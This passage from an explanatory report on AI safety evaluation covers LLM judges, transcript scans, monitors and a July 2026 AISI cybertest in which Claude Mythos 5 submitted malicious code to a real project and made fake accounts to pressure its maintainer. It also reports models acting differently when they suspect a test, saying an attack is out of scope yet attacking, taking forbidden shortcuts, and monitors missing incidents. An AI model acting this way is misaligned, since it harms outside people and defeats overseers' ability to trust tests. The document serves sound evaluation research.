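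Zhang and colleagues had six other models review 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was Challenger, target and judge. The reviewers agreed with the original verdict 97.1% of the time in cases about hallucination (false claims that a model presents as fact) and 98.7% of the time in cases about expressing uncertainty. In the uncertainty cases, however, they rated the judge's assessment as correct only 89.7% of the time.

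This is agreement between language models, which may share the same mistakes, rather than accuracy measured against experts. It is also too coarse for the reviewer's arithmetic, because 97% agreement could mean a false-alarm rate of 3% or of almost zero, and a 3% rate would triple the number of false flags in the middle column.

Testers can detect some failures without relying on a judge's opinion. CART's mock tools record every action, and the researchers planted a marker that shows whether an agent obeyed instructions hidden in a document. This rule-based check is like checking whether a car moved off before a school bus retracted its stop arm.

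Anthropic had to look for failures in ordinary use after discovering that its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. Experts spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 750 years of full-time work.

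An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. The automated search that selected those transcripts overlooked a set with internet access, so the judge was never given the transcript of that incident. Anthropic found it only while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator.

Judges can also read a transcript of a failure and not flag it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A monitor that catches 90% of failures in one generation of models may therefore catch fewer in the next.

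### The July 2026 incident

AISI's own cybersecurity tests produced a failure of this kind. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

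The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Record reports that AISI acknowledged its own test settings had partly enabled the behaviour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem, so no clever search was necessary. As with Waymo's closed freeway lanes, the difficult part was setting up the right conditions and noticing the result. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI discovered the incident when its security team saw unexpected data leaving a test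 system, and quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

During the run, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI could not tell at first how far the model believed its actions were fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the incident with different information.

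### Replay without a seed

An agent on a long task eventually reaches the limit of how much text it can process at once. It then writes a *compaction summary* of its work so far and continues from that. The AISI researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access generated fake results for the model's commands.

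| | Replay of an ACAS X encounter | Replay of the AISI incident |
|---|---|---|
| What restores the past | The same random seeds, from the beginning | An edited summary |
| Surroundings | Identical manoeuvres | New tool results that a model invents |
| System under test | Gives the same advisories | Samples new text each time |
| Result | The same outcome every time | The share of runs that end in an attack |

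Even the replays without the added facts differed slightly from the original situation, because the researchers replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral wording in every version. The replays therefore can't establish exactly why the original attack happened. They are better suited to showing whether a particular piece of information would have changed the model's behaviour, because the researchers could alter that information and run the same moment many times.

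Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 replays for each number of added facts, from none to 16, and counted a run as continuing the attack even if the model only prepared for one. With all 16 facts in the summary, Mythos 5 continued in every run. In a further test, they added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. They rightly stress those three runs, but the instruction also had a much larger effect than all the facts combined.

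The researchers also paused the task and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer. After about four added facts, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the seven models, including Mythos 5, so the size of the gap depends on how the question is worded.

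If a search had been guided by the model's answers about what it would do, it would have rated many of these situations as safe. This limits the use of such questions to save money, even though asking takes seconds and running an agent through a long task can take hours.

All 25 replays began when Mythos 5 was already about to attack someone, so the 25 out of 25 result shows only how often it continued from that point. To estimate the probability that it attacks someone during such a task, testers would have to multiply that rate by the chance of reaching that point, as multilevel splitting does. If one run in 1,000 reached it and every such run continued, the overall rate would be 0.1%.

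### A hundred invented scenarios

To test whether the incident was isolated, the researchers generated 100 scenarios in which an agent had already failed several times at a cybersecurity task. They used Petri to run each scenario two to five times for most models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Runs that reached an attempted delivery |
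|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The researchers divided the path to delivery into five stages, beginning with investigating an outsider. The stage a model reached could serve as a miss distance. This measure is rough, because a model may skip a stage, but a search could use it to favour scenarios in which a model went further than usual before stopping.

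Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but in their reasoning Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may well have been closer to failing, so a scenario with fewer obstacles would be a sensible next test. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

Opus 5 was the auditor, the judge and one of the models under test in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating these roles. Rescoring a sample with another judge would show whether Opus 5's verdicts, including those on its own runs, affect the ranking.

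### When the model suspects a test

A language model may recognise that it is in a simulation, which a simulated aircraft cannot do. AISI distinguishes two forms of test awareness that can bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid in reality, making the measured failure rate too high, while one that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may behave unusually well, making the rate too low.

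In 89% of its runs of the hundred scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. Such statements appeared in 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in fewer than 10% of each other model's runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is therefore hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their main replay results.

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one.

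Newer Anthropic models attacked far less and much more often raised the possibility that they were being tested. AISI says it can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the change.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, the measured failure rate will be 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that 300 runs will include no failures. Counting only the 15 or so runs in which the model states no suspicion removes most of the bias, if the model states its suspicions. But there is still a 21% chance that 15 such runs will include no failures, and they may come from unusually easy scenarios.

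The tests lack a situation that the model takes to be real. If the simulator can't produce one, more runs won't help, for the same reason that a longer search couldn't find road conditions missing from Waymo's simulator.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, so a model's statement that nothing is real doesn't make its actions harmless. A clean result from a model that recognises the test deserves much less weight.

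### What testers have tried

One approach is to measure how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment in an environment designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding a single sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

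Fable 5.2 also had a low shortcut rate across a wider set of such environments, averaging about 10% compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. This suggests that its good record comes partly from recognising traps, although one task is weak evidence.

Anthropic's testers also look for test awareness in a model's internal activity, a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that such awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices improved or worsened the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's failure rates for test awareness.

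Other testers try to make the scenario more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as coding assistants at an AI company, looking for sabotage of safety research, and found no confirmed cases. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models believed the work was real. The July replays began from a real transcript, which should also help, but GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested was still too high for AISI to rely on its results.

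An adaptive search could reward the auditor for producing scenarios that resemble real transcripts as well as for finding failures, much as adaptive stress testing favors likely failures over unlikely ones. If the auditor is rewarded only for failures, and the model misbehaves mainly when its surroundings look fake, the auditor will learn to produce fake-looking scenarios.

Tests built from real usage start with more realistic material. Williams and colleagues, for example, made fairly accurate forecasts by replaying real chats. Agents are harder to test by replay, because a new model may run a command that its predecessor never ran, and the simulator then has to generate a result that was never recorded.

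Testers can at least judge the simulation against real usage. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed awareness of being in a simulation during genuine internal work. That figure may not be based on the same definition as AISI's 89% for GPT-6 Astra, but a gap that large suggests the invented scenarios still look quite different from real work. Testers could measure both rates for the same model with the same judge and revise the scenarios until the rates are close.
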